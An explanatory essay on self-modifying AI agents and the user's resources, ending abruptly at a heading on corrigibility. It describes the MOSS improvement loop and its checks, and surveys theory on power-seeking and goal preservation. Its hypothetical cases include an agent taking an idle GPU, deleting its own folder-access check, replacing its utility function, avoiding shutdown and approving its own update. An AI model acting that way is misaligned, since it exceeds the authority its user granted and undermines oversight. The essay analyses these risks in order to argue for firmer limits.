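# Self-modifying AI systems and the user's resources: why a system that rewrites itself needs firmer limits on what it may touch

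## What is a self-modifying AI system, and which resources belong to its user?

A self-modifying AI system is one that makes lasting changes to its own instructions, memory, tools, code or model. Some of these systems already answer messages, run commands and edit files for ordinary users, on the user's machine and with the user's accounts and money. Between tasks, they revise the software they run on. One argument in AI safety holds that a system that can rewrite itself needs firmer limits on what it may touch than a fixed program does, because the software that acts after a rewrite is different from the software the user approved.

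A self-modifying AI system changes itself on the user's machine, and may do so repeatedly. An ordinary program also changes when its maker ships an update, but a person outside the program writes that change and is responsible for it. The version that results from a self-modification is the system's successor, even if only one line differs. Self-improvement is the narrower case in which a measure of performance guides the changes. An agent that saves a note to its memory has modified itself. If a test score determines whether the note stays, this is self-improvement, although the score may rise without the agent getting better.

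### The model, the harness and what can change

Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Its replies depend on its weights, the numbers (often billions) it learned in training. A model alone only produces text, so to open a file it needs a harness, the software around it that provides instructions, memory, tools and a control loop. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), summarises this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness assembles the prompt, processes the answer, calls outside tools, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each step. If the model writes a command to delete a file, the file is deleted only after the harness passes that command to the operating system. A change to the harness can therefore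 give a model access to more resources without changing its weights.

Instructions and memory are the easiest parts to change because they are text. An agent can add a line to its standing instructions, and the next session starts from the altered version. It can also give itself tools that nobody installed, for example by writing a script that downloads web pages. At a deeper level, it can change its harness code, which routes messages, stores what must survive between sessions, and runs checks before an action goes through. Weights change only through further training, which takes far more memory and computing than running the model. If the model sits on a provider's servers, an agent on the user's laptop normally cannot alter the weights at all. A system may also change its improvement procedure, the code that proposes changes, tests them and picks the ones to keep, and an edit to that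 code affects every later edit.

Most self-modifying systems in everyday use make only limited changes to themselves. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with four others built for real users and reports that those four edit skills (written procedures that an agent can call on), prompts or memory, but not the harness. The boundary is less clear than this comparison suggests, because the paper's bibliography lists a companion project to Hermes Agent, one of the four, that also evolves prompts and code. Research prototypes go further. SICA, a coding agent, edits its own implementation to raise its benchmark score; the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of self-edited variants to build on; and HyperAgents makes the improvement procedure itself editable.

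Cai and colleagues argue that editing code works better than editing text. A new instruction works only if the model reads it and complies, and it has less effect as other notes accumulate over the weeks. Code takes effect every time it runs. They add that code can express anything a prompt can. That is a fair claim about what code can represent, but we learn little from it about which edits a system will find or whether anyone can review them. The same contrast applies to limits. A written instruction to stay out of a folder works only if the model complies, while a check in the harness holds on every run until a person or the system edits it.

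### One turn of the improvement loop

An improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which a system proposes a change to itself, tests it, and keeps or rejects it. In a simple version, the system runs its current code on some tasks and records what went wrong. It gives that record to a language model and asks for an edit, applies the edit to a copy of itself, and compares the two versions' scores on test tasks. If the copy does better, it replaces the running version and the next cycle starts from there; if not, the system discards it. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would accept a change only after proving that it helps. Practical systems rely on tests instead, and a test covers only what somebody thought to score. An edit that raises the score but also makes the system read twice as many of the user's files will pass unless the test measures how many files the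 system reads.

MOSS, which Cai and colleagues published in May 2026, runs such a loop on agents in production. They tried it on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works through Slack, Discord and other channels. The loop starts from failures in real use. A scheduled job scans the logs of recent conversations, a scoring step marks the passages where the agent did badly, and those passages go into a batch, which closes at eight by default. If the user complains in conversation, the agent can also flag the session for the same scoring.

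A command then starts the repair, and MOSS hands the editing to a separate coding agent (it supports Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and two others). This coding agent works through seven stages:

1. It locates the fault from the record of failures.
2. It plans a fix, naming the files to change.
3. It reviews the plan, and sends it back if the plan is off target or too narrow.
4. It writes the code.
5. It reviews the code against the plan.
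6. It scores the new version on four to seven points per task.
7. It gives a verdict.

After the code review, MOSS builds the new version and runs it in temporary containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine. The new version repeats every task in the batch several times before scoring. The loop ends when the verdict is that the batch is fixed, that the model has reached the limit of its ability, or that no patch within the current harness can help. Otherwise, another round begins with the latest scores as input. If several rounds pass without progress, MOSS stops at the best result so far.

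MOSS then notifies the user and waits. After the user agrees, a supervising process outside the container stops the old version, starts the new one and monitors it for 90 seconds, running four checks every five seconds. After three clean passes in a row, the swap becomes permanent. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last version known to work. The checks cover only whether the new version is up and responding, not which files it opens or what it sends over the network.

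The user's sessions, memory, credentials and settings sit outside the container, on storage that the host attaches to whichever version is live, so each new version inherits its predecessor's saved credentials unchanged. The temporary containers have no access to that storage and run on an isolated network. This protects the user during the trials, but it also means the new version first holds the real credentials after the trials are over. Cai and colleagues make rollback mandatory for much the same reason: a candidate can pass its trials and still fail in live use.

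The user approves through an "apply" command, typically by telling the agent in conversation, and the agent then runs the command through its own shell tool. The agent can therefore run the command without the user's agreement, though it is not permitted to. In the published experiment, the researchers had the consent step acknowledged automatically so that the run could finish without a person.

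That experiment used two auditing tasks, each in Chinese and in English, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the model. After one round, the mean score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no change to the model. One of the four versions reached 0.90, and the other three stayed below the pass mark of 0.75. The same four tasks were used to find the fault and to test the repair, with three trials each, so the results show that the loop can repair failures it has been pointed at, but not whether the agent became better or worse at other work. The edit touched three files, added 177 lines and removed one. Part of it was a new rule that blocks a certain pattern of shell command before the command runs. MOSS had therefore changed the code that controls which of the agent's actions are allowed, and although it made that code stricter here, a similar edit could as easily loosen it.

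### The user's resources, and permission to use them

The host is the machine, accounts and services that a system runs on and someone else controls. The user's resources are the files, storage, computing time, credentials, money and network access that the user controls there and the system could use or alter. The user can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't make a file secret again once it has left the machine. A saved password is valuable because it opens an account somewhere else. When a system uses idle computing time, the owner pays for the electricity and may want the processor an hour later.

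Self-improvement uses resources beyond those the user's tasks need. MOSS calls a coding agent at every stage and starts several containers in every round. The user chooses a light, standard or deep setting, which scales the number of rounds and trials together. The coding agent runs directly on the host because editing needs the host's shell and network connection, so it has more access than the container it rewrites.

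A system's capability is what it can do, while its authority is what it is permitted to do on the user's behalf. A cleaner with a key to the whole house may have permission to enter only the kitchen, and learning to pick locks would not change that permission. Self-modification often aims at more capability, which is legitimate, but only the user can give the system more authority. The user does this through grants, each of which is a specific permission with a scope and a budget, such as "edit the files in this folder". Each grant has an effect ceiling, an outer limit that the system cannot raise through anything it does or shows, including better test scores.

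### Laboratories that build their next model with AI

Much of the news about AI that builds AI concerns a different arrangement, in which a laboratory uses its current model to help build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that went into production and that the company could attribute to Claude. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

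In September Anthropic added a measure of research work. As of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" is the second-highest of six levels on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and it means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. No area that Anthropic measured had reached the top level, where no person takes part. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the company rated itself, using internal records that included Slack messages.

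In an outside review in November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

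These numbers are good evidence of the speed of AI research, but we can learn little from them about the risk to an outside user's laptop. Anthropic controls the accounts, the budget and the internal platform on which its agents work, and its staff still choose most of the goals. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any given time in August, and that a monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Someone whose assistant rewrites its harness overnight did not build the assistant, owns everything it might damage, and has no such monitor unless somebody supplies one. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and it says that AI has not reached that stage. The case for firmer limits on a user's machine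 does not depend on AI reaching it, because MOSS already replaces the harness of a working assistant that holds its user's credentials.

### A coding agent on a laptop

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between capability and authority. A user installs a coding agent on a laptop and lets it edit one project folder, spend 20 dollars on model calls, run one process and rewrite its own harness. The laptop also holds private files, saved passwords and an idle graphics processor, a chip that can train and run AI models. Suppose the agent runs under the user's account, as coding agents commonly do, and nothing else restricts its access.

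| On the laptop | What the agent is able to do | What the user permits |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Read, change and delete anything in it | Edit it |
| Model calls | Spend as much as the access key allows | Spend up to 20 dollars |
| Processes | Start many | Run one |
| The agent's harness | Rewrite it | Rewrite it |
| Private files | Read, copy, change and delete them | Nothing |
| Saved passwords | Often read them, and log in elsewhere | Nothing |
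| Idle graphics processor | Run computations on it | Nothing |

The harness is the only row where ability and permission match, but that permission creates a problem. Suppose the agent rewrites its harness so that tests run in a second process alongside the main one. The work goes faster and the score rises. The user permitted changes to the harness code but allowed only one process, and the new version runs two. If the harness also keeps the count of processes or dollars, the agent can edit that count too. The user's effect ceiling remains one folder, 20 dollars and one process for this version of the agent and every successor.

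## Why would a system that improves itself seek more resources?

The laptop in the example has an idle graphics processor that the coding agent could use, but the user has not offered it and the agent's task does not mention it. According to an argument from 2008, a capable system would still have a reason to take such a resource, because more computing power helps with almost any goal. Using the processor would then be an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal.

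### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) opened his paper *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot. The robot seems harmless, but he argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot needs no malice for this. The argument has four premises:

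1. The system has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. Most goals take computing, energy, money or materials, and having more of these usually allows a better result.
3. An improvement to the system's own software or hardware costs something once and helps with everything it does afterwards.
4. The goal gives no weight to what other people lose.

The conclusion is that a sufficiently powerful system will improve itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless its goal says otherwise.

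In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) considers the chess robot, whose goal is to win as many games as it can against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks, and its goal gives it no reason not to. The robot would also want to improve its search algorithm early, so that more games benefit. Finally, it would divide its resources to win the most games. If an extra hour of computing wins more games when spent on openings than on endgames, the robot should move hours to openings until an extra hour on either wins equally many.

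Omohundro calls these tendencies drives. A drive in his sense is a tendency that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it, so it follows from the goal and need not resemble an urge. (He also expects systems to protect their goals from change, which *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes.)

The argument is valid, but some systems do not fit its premises. A program that answers one question and stops has almost no later work that an improvement could help with. Designers also have some control over what the goal leaves out. A robot that counted breaking into someone's computer as worse than losing a thousand games would mostly avoid doing it. Omohundro's remedy was to build systems with cooperative goals and surround them with laws and enforcement.

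In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) doubts that operating-system barriers around a system's code would prevent self-improvement. He argues that an intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve. It could build a separate program to do the computations it cannot do itself, or add a new layer on top of its code and edit only that. These examples are good evidence that a system could get around a ban on self-modification. They are weaker evidence against a barrier around the user's files, because a helper program that runs under the same restricted account meets the same barrier.

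### Which improvements need new resources?

An agent can get better at its work without taking more resources. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, sorts improvements by the part of the system that changes, from the hardware at the bottom to the goal at the top. He counts extra hardware as self-improvement even if the system's code stays the same. The table applies his levels, except the goal level, to a user's machine.

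| Level | Example | What it takes from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A better search algorithm | Nothing new to run it, but computing time to test it |
| Learning | Reading the web, training on new data | Data, network access, computing time |
| Hardware | Running on more machines or specialised chips | Processors, electricity, money |
| Copies | Several instances working in parallel | Memory and computing time for each copy |
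| Outside resources | Buying services, hiring a programmer | Money, accounts, credentials |

Turchin guesses that more hardware could give an early system a gain of 100 to 1,000 times or more, while compilers that optimise their own code gain about 20% and then level off. These are rough estimates from a draft paper, so we can't rely on the figures, but the comparison suggests why a system might turn to the host's hardware after the easy gains in code run out. Turchin adds that parallel copies typically bring logarithmic returns, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 8 copies to 16 helps about as much as going from one to two, but takes eight times as many new copies.

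Some of the most valuable resources are tiny. Turchin's example is a password that lets an AI out of its original computer. Stealing a password would use almost none of a budget for storage and processor time, but the password could open every account the user has.

Even a better algorithm takes computing time to test. According to a chess programmer whom Turchin consulted, showing with high confidence that a new version of a chess program is 1% better takes more than 10,000 games against the old version. A home computer needs about a day to play that many. The new version might win 5,050 of the 10,000, but if it were only as strong as the old one, it would still win at least that many about one time in six, ignoring draws. Reducing that chance to about one in forty would take some 40,000 games, or four days. The number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the improvement, so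 detecting one half as large takes four times as many. An improvement loop that has already found the large gains therefore has a use for more and more computing time, even if it changes only code.

Turchin lists three conditions for a system to start improving itself on its own. It must have a model of itself, have access to its own code, and conclude that its goal requires self-improvement. It might reach that conclusion if the goal is open-ended, if the system is too weak to achieve the goal in its current form, or if it demands complete certainty of success. Today's self-modifying agents, such as MOSS, can skip this reasoning because people build the improvement loop for them. It is still unclear whether such a system would go beyond what it was granted to get more resources that the loop could use.

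### What Turner and colleagues proved

Omohundro made his argument informally, and critics replied that he was projecting human ambition onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into theorems. It uses Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

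They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, the formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward it gets for starting there, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If it can choose among three states in this way, its power is 3/4.

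The proofs work by swapping rewards. Suppose that going left leads to one place where the agent can stay for good, and going right leads to two. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the reward on the left with one of those on the right makes right better. Each arrangement of rewards that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left. With three different rewards, right is better in two thirds of the arrangements.

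Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action when at least half of the arrangements of any given set of rewards favour it. One of their results holds at every discount rate, but it requires the future after one action to contain an exact copy of the future after the other, which is true in few environments. Their main theorem covers more environments and shows that agents that maximise average reward over the long run (γ = 1) tend to end up in the larger set of lasting outcomes. Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave, so if the agent could settle in several other states instead, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

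*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the earlier paper's bound of at least half. In a toy example with three places to settle besides shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the arrangements, so the incentive to avoid it grows with the number of alternatives.

None of this proves that an optimal agent gathers resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when later rewards count almost as much as present ones. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but with random rewards the action leading to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

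The main theorems also leave out self-improvement, since a policy that is already optimal has nothing to improve. An appendix fills part of this gap by measuring power relative to the best policy the agent knows. Its example has five end states, two of which are very hard to find. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. After it learns to reach three of the end states it has 3/4, and an agent that can reach all five has 5/6. The environment stays the same, so the whole increase comes from the agent's better policy. Learning also changes which branch the agent should take. The branch with more known end states looks better at first, but the other is better for an agent that can find the hidden ones. Similarly, a graphics processor is useless to a coding agent that cannot program it, but may be worth taking for a successor that can.

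The theorems establish much less about trained systems. They describe policies that are optimal for a reward function, and training rarely produces an optimal policy. They assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, whereas an agent on a laptop sees only the files and messages it has opened. They also count all arrangements of rewards equally, although developers choose rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect the main conclusions to carry over, and they point out that a developer may find it hard to specify a reward that creates no bad incentive. This is a good reason to test trained agents for resource-seeking, but not a basis for estimating how often they do it.

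### Useful to have is not the same as worth taking

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals lead to the same means, such as self-improvement and resource acquisition. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the case for this thesis confuses the claim that resources would be useful to an agent that had them with the claim that pursuing them is rational. The first may be true without the second, because the pursuit has drawbacks and may fail. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him with his ends, but he still isn't going to try to become one. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources on the way makes you wait longer.

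To test the stronger claim, Gallow supposes that an AI's desires come at random from all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than chance would. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to luck, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself.

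This conflicts less with the theorems than it first appears. Turner and colleagues and Gallow both find a tendency to keep options open, but Gallow denies that this amounts to seeking power in any ordinary sense. Having more options takes longer to consider, for example, and may cause resentment in others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a desire for power may be too weak to lead to disaster, just as a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals. They think the exact strength of convergence arguments is unsettled.

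Gallow's result is a good reply to the claim that almost any intelligent system would grab resources. It applies less to a coding agent whose improvement loop rewards a higher test score, because that goal is far from random and computing power often helps with it directly. Whether such an agent takes a resource depends on how much the resource helps, what the agent loses by taking it, and what else it could do. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that convergence arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The calculation below uses a simple account, in which an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely.

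### The idle processor, in numbers

Consider the laptop agent again, with invented numbers. Using the idle graphics processor raises its chance of success by 0.04 per task. A success is worth 1 to the agent, and the cost it assigns to the intrusion is also 1. If the processor helps with n tasks and the agent pays the cost once, it gains by intruding when

n × 0.04 × 1 > 1

For a single task, the gain is 0.04 and the loss is 1, so the agent abstains. If a night on the processor instead lets the agent train a small bug-finding model that it can use for its next 100 tasks, the gain is 4 and the loss is still 1, so the agent uses the processor. The break-even point is 25 tasks.

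The agent gives the user's property the same weight in both cases, but more tasks benefit in the second because self-modification can turn one night of computing into a lasting gain. Stolen money would have a similar effect if the agent could spend it on later tasks, so the result depends on how long the benefit lasts, whether or not the agent rewrites itself. An agent that discounts future tasks heavily would still abstain. If each task counts for 90% as much as the one before it, the gain over any number of tasks stays below 0.04 / (1 − 0.9), or 0.4. Even an endless series of tasks justifies the intrusion only if each counts for more than about 96% as much as the one before it.

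If the agent assigns no penalty to using the processor, any gain is enough reason to use it for the first task. Omohundro's chess robot is an example, because its goal contains nothing about other people's computers. The same can happen by accident if an agent avoids intrusion only because someone might notice. The penalty then falls towards zero whenever the agent is confident that nobody is watching.

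Raising the penalty to 5 would deter the agent over 100 tasks, where the gain is 4, but not over 200, where the gain is 8. A developer who relies on a penalty therefore has to know in advance how many tasks an improvement will serve, including tasks carried out by the agent's successors. Applying a penalty of 1 for every task that benefits would solve this, because the gain per task is only 0.04. But the agent uses the processor for one night and keeps the tool for months, so somebody would have to trace each later success back to that night.

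An absolute bar removes the intrusion from the agent's options before it compares any gains, so the number of later tasks no longer matters. The bar has to apply to particular actions, such as opening the processor's device file. The user's effect ceiling has this form, and it holds however much a better tool would be worth. If the agent instead treated the intrusion as an infinite loss, it could hardly do anything, because almost any command has a tiny chance of touching the processor by mistake, and even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain.

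Offering a permitted alternative can also remove the agent's incentive to intrude. Suppose the agent could get three quarters of the same improvement by rewriting its search code, which the user allows. The processor then adds only 0.01 per task, or 1 over 100 tasks, and intruding is no longer worthwhile. But if the two improvements add up instead of replacing each other, the processor is still worth 4, and the incentive to intrude is unchanged.

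### Would a system refuse to improve itself?

Everything so far assumes that a system gains from a better successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that it might lose. He starts from the usual reasons for people to be wary of a highly capable AI: its goals may differ from theirs, it may compete with them for resources, and nobody knows how to reliably make it pursue the goals they intend. He then applies the same reasons to an AI deciding whether to build a more capable version of itself. When he writes that the AI "fears" its successor, he means only that it acts as if it did.

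In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI and gives it a copy of its own goal. If that goal credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two become competitors, and the stronger AI does best by eliminating the original. The first AI could avoid this by giving both systems one shared score to maximize. Salib doubts that this is enough, partly because a trained system may end up pursuing something that only correlated with its assigned goal during training.

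His conclusion that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely" depends on three claims: that some AIs would have reason to avoid it, that such AIs are more likely to appear than reckless ones, and that they could jointly resist the pressure of an arms race. He bases the second claim on the order in which AIs gain abilities. An AI of roughly human ability could understand the danger of a misaligned successor, since people already do, but would still find it hard to align one. He therefore predicts that progress would pause around that level, at least if the decision were up to AIs. Today's agents do not test this prediction, because people start their improvement loops and choose what the loops reward.

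Salib's argument has real force when a system retrains its own weights, but it is much weaker for improvements that leave the system's goals and reasoning alone. Running the same program on a faster processor, adding memory or fixing a slow piece of code doesn't create a new mind with new goals, so the system would have little reason to distrust the result. The same holds for new data that it can look up when needed. Greater speed still carries some risk, because a faster agent gets through more steps before anyone checks on it.

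This reply creates a problem for the user, because the improvements that raise the least distrust include those in the hardware row of the table, which draw most directly on the host. An agent that took Salib's warning seriously might leave its weights and core code unchanged and still have good reason to run them on the idle graphics processor.

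## Would a system keep its own limits when it rewrites itself?

The laptop's owner lets the coding agent rewrite its harness, and wants every successor to stay within one folder, 20 dollars and one process. Whether they do depends partly on how the agent chooses its rewrites. Most theoretical work on this question studies agents that maximise a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. Such an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. Today's language-model agents don't choose this way, so we can learn from the theory which designs would keep a limit, but not how a particular product will behave.

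### A proof before every rewrite

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, which accepts a change to itself only after proving that the change helps. It starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. The searcher works from axioms, statements it takes as true. They describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and the rewards and penalties that make up the machine's utility. There might be a penalty for the time a computation takes, or for a robot bumping into an obstacle.

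The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove that each one helps. It extends a proof only through a fixed set of instructions, which cannot add an incorrect step. If it proves that switching to the new code now gives higher expected utility than keeping the old code, the machine immediately switches to the new code, which may also replace the proof searcher. The expected utility of keeping the old code accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine passes up a small gain if waiting has higher expected utility.

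This makes the machine very cautious, because it has to ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and a real machine also runs out of time and memory. It might prove that a new sorting routine is faster, but it could hardly prove that a new prompt makes a language model write better code.

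That caution protects the user's folder only if the axioms mention it. Suppose they reward passed tests, penalize computing time and leave out everything else. A check that blocks access to other folders takes a little time on every file operation. If the machine can prove that deleting the check saves this time without making any test fail, it deletes the check.

### Three agents that value a rewrite differently

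Omohundro expected a system to protect its goal, because future versions that share the goal are more likely to achieve it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this claim in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step, an agent in their model acts on the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. They measure its performance by the original utility function, which they assume captures what the designers want.

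Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the text interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it enters the command depends on its value function, the formula by which it ranks actions. The table compares the three formulas using invented numbers. Proper play earns 0.6 per move, and careless play after the replacement earns 0.1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a constant amount per move adds up to ten times that amount over an endless future.

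| Agent | Value of an action | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u_new(h) + γ V(h, π)] | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | E[u_old(h) + γ V(h, π)] | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | E[u_old(h) + γ V(h, π_new)] | 6 | 1 |

h is the history after the action and the environment's response, and E averages over the possible responses. The agent has u_old and the policy π when it decides, and the action installs u_new and π_new. V is the value of everything that follows, and the agent calculates it in the same way.

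The hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Replacing its function with one that scores every move as 1 gives the highest possible score, so at least one optimal plan always includes the replacement. Afterwards, the agent has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it acts only to survive and keep collecting that score, and it may be hard for people to stop it.

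The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy would continue. It expects to go on playing well after the replacement, so both options look equally good and it may choose either. Such an agent could cause damage by accident, for example by breaking its own circuitry because its model of the world does not include the agent.

The realistic agent predicts what its changed self would do and scores that future with its current utility function. Because the new version would play badly, the agent leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function. In their proof, installing a policy that would act worse after even one possible response from the environment lowers the expected utility, so an optimal agent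 never installs it. The same reasoning then applies to the next version.

Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains. The later theorem also allows changes that leave expected utility the same, and shows that they are harmless. The designer therefore doesn't need to penalise self-modification itself, and the agent can still make its code faster.

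The theorem is narrower than it may seem. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological, since these agents maximise exactly what is used to measure their performance. They also assume that the agent knows how each action would change the agent itself. The theorem covers changes to the agent but not to the signals it receives, so a realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

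An improvement loop can resemble any of these agents. It behaves like the hedonistic agent if each new version supplies its own scoring script and the loop accepts the resulting scores. It is closer to the realistic agent if it runs each new version on test tasks and scores the results with the old script, at least for behaviour that the tests cover.

### A limit inside the goal and a limit beside it

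Suppose the laptop agent is realistic and its utility is the number of tasks it completes out of 100. The instruction to stay in the folder is a separate rule, which the harness enforces with a check. A successor would complete 80 tasks with the check in place, but could complete 86 without it by borrowing code from the user's other projects. The agent therefore removes the check. The theorem still holds, because 86 completed tasks are better than 80 by the goal the agent started with.

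If the goal itself deducts one point for each file opened outside the folder, the agent's choice depends on how many such files its successor would open without the check. The agent keeps the check if the successor would open ten and score 76, but removes it if the successor would open only three and score 83.

A harsher goal would give zero to any run in which the agent leaves the folder. The agent might still remove the check, because it weighs the zero by its probability. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that an unchecked successor will leave the folder, removing the check is worth 0.95 × 86, or about 82 tasks, compared with 80 for keeping it. The agent keeps the check only if it puts the risk above about 7%. If the true risk is above that threshold but the agent's estimate is below it, the agent will remove a check that its own goal favours keeping.

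The theorem also implies that each successor inherits any mistake in the goal. For example, if "outside the folder" means a path on the disk, an agent that copies a private file into the folder and then reads the copy may lose only one point.

### Small errors and lost lessons

A realistic agent avoids harmful rewrites because it always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent falls slightly short. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if the expected utility of its choice is at most ε below the best available. Their main result is that by step t a self-modifying ε-optimizer may lose up to

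min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

of the utility that it could still obtain from then on. The second term is simply the most there is to lose.

Because the agent discounts the future, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step. The agent's total error at the first step is at most ε, so γ^(t−1) × δ is at most ε, and δ can be as large as ε / γ^(t−1). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could achieve.

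On the laptop, each step might be a day. Removing the folder check saves a few seconds today but ruins the user's records in ten weeks. The agent gives a loss ten weeks away almost no weight, so it can make this change and stay within its tiny error. Giving little weight to later outcomes also made the agent in the earlier example less likely to take the idle graphics processor. A designer who shortens an agent's horizon so that it takes fewer resources may therefore make it less careful about how it rewrites itself.

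Other imperfections do not build up in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, its loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ), or 0.2 in this example, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues find similar fixed bounds for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or a wrong discount factor. An agent with a slightly wrong goal preserves that goal, so the error stays the same size.

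The growing loss is the worst an imperfect agent could suffer, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents come close to it. Their model also lets the agent make any modification at any time and leaves out people who might step in. Even so, their result means we can't assume that an almost perfect agent would be almost as safe as a perfect one.

An agent can also keep its goal but lose its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a "utility-learning tension", in which an edit may raise the agent's score on limited evidence but make it worse at generalizing from data. In one of their examples, a learner sorts numbers into two classes with a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its utility. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different numbers, even random labels,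 so a perfect fit to 20 examples is no evidence that the learner will classify a new number correctly.

They measure this flexibility by capacity, for instance the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Their theorem shows that an agent keeps its guarantee of learning from enough examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the whole collection of rules it could reach through its own edits has a capacity below a fixed bound. They propose allowing an edit only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the number of training examples.

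*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety, on the grounds that human feedback is a learning signal. Suppose the user corrects the laptop agent 20 times for opening personal documents. A successor with too much capacity might memorise those 20 file names without learning that personal documents are off limits, and then open a 21st.

The theorem is a better guide to what can be guaranteed than to what will happen. Large neural networks have enough capacity to memorise much of their training data, yet they often generalise well, so an agent that exceeds the bound may still learn. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent draws from an unchanging source, but on a laptop the agent's own actions affect which files and tasks it sees next.

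### Why corrigibility has to pass to the successor

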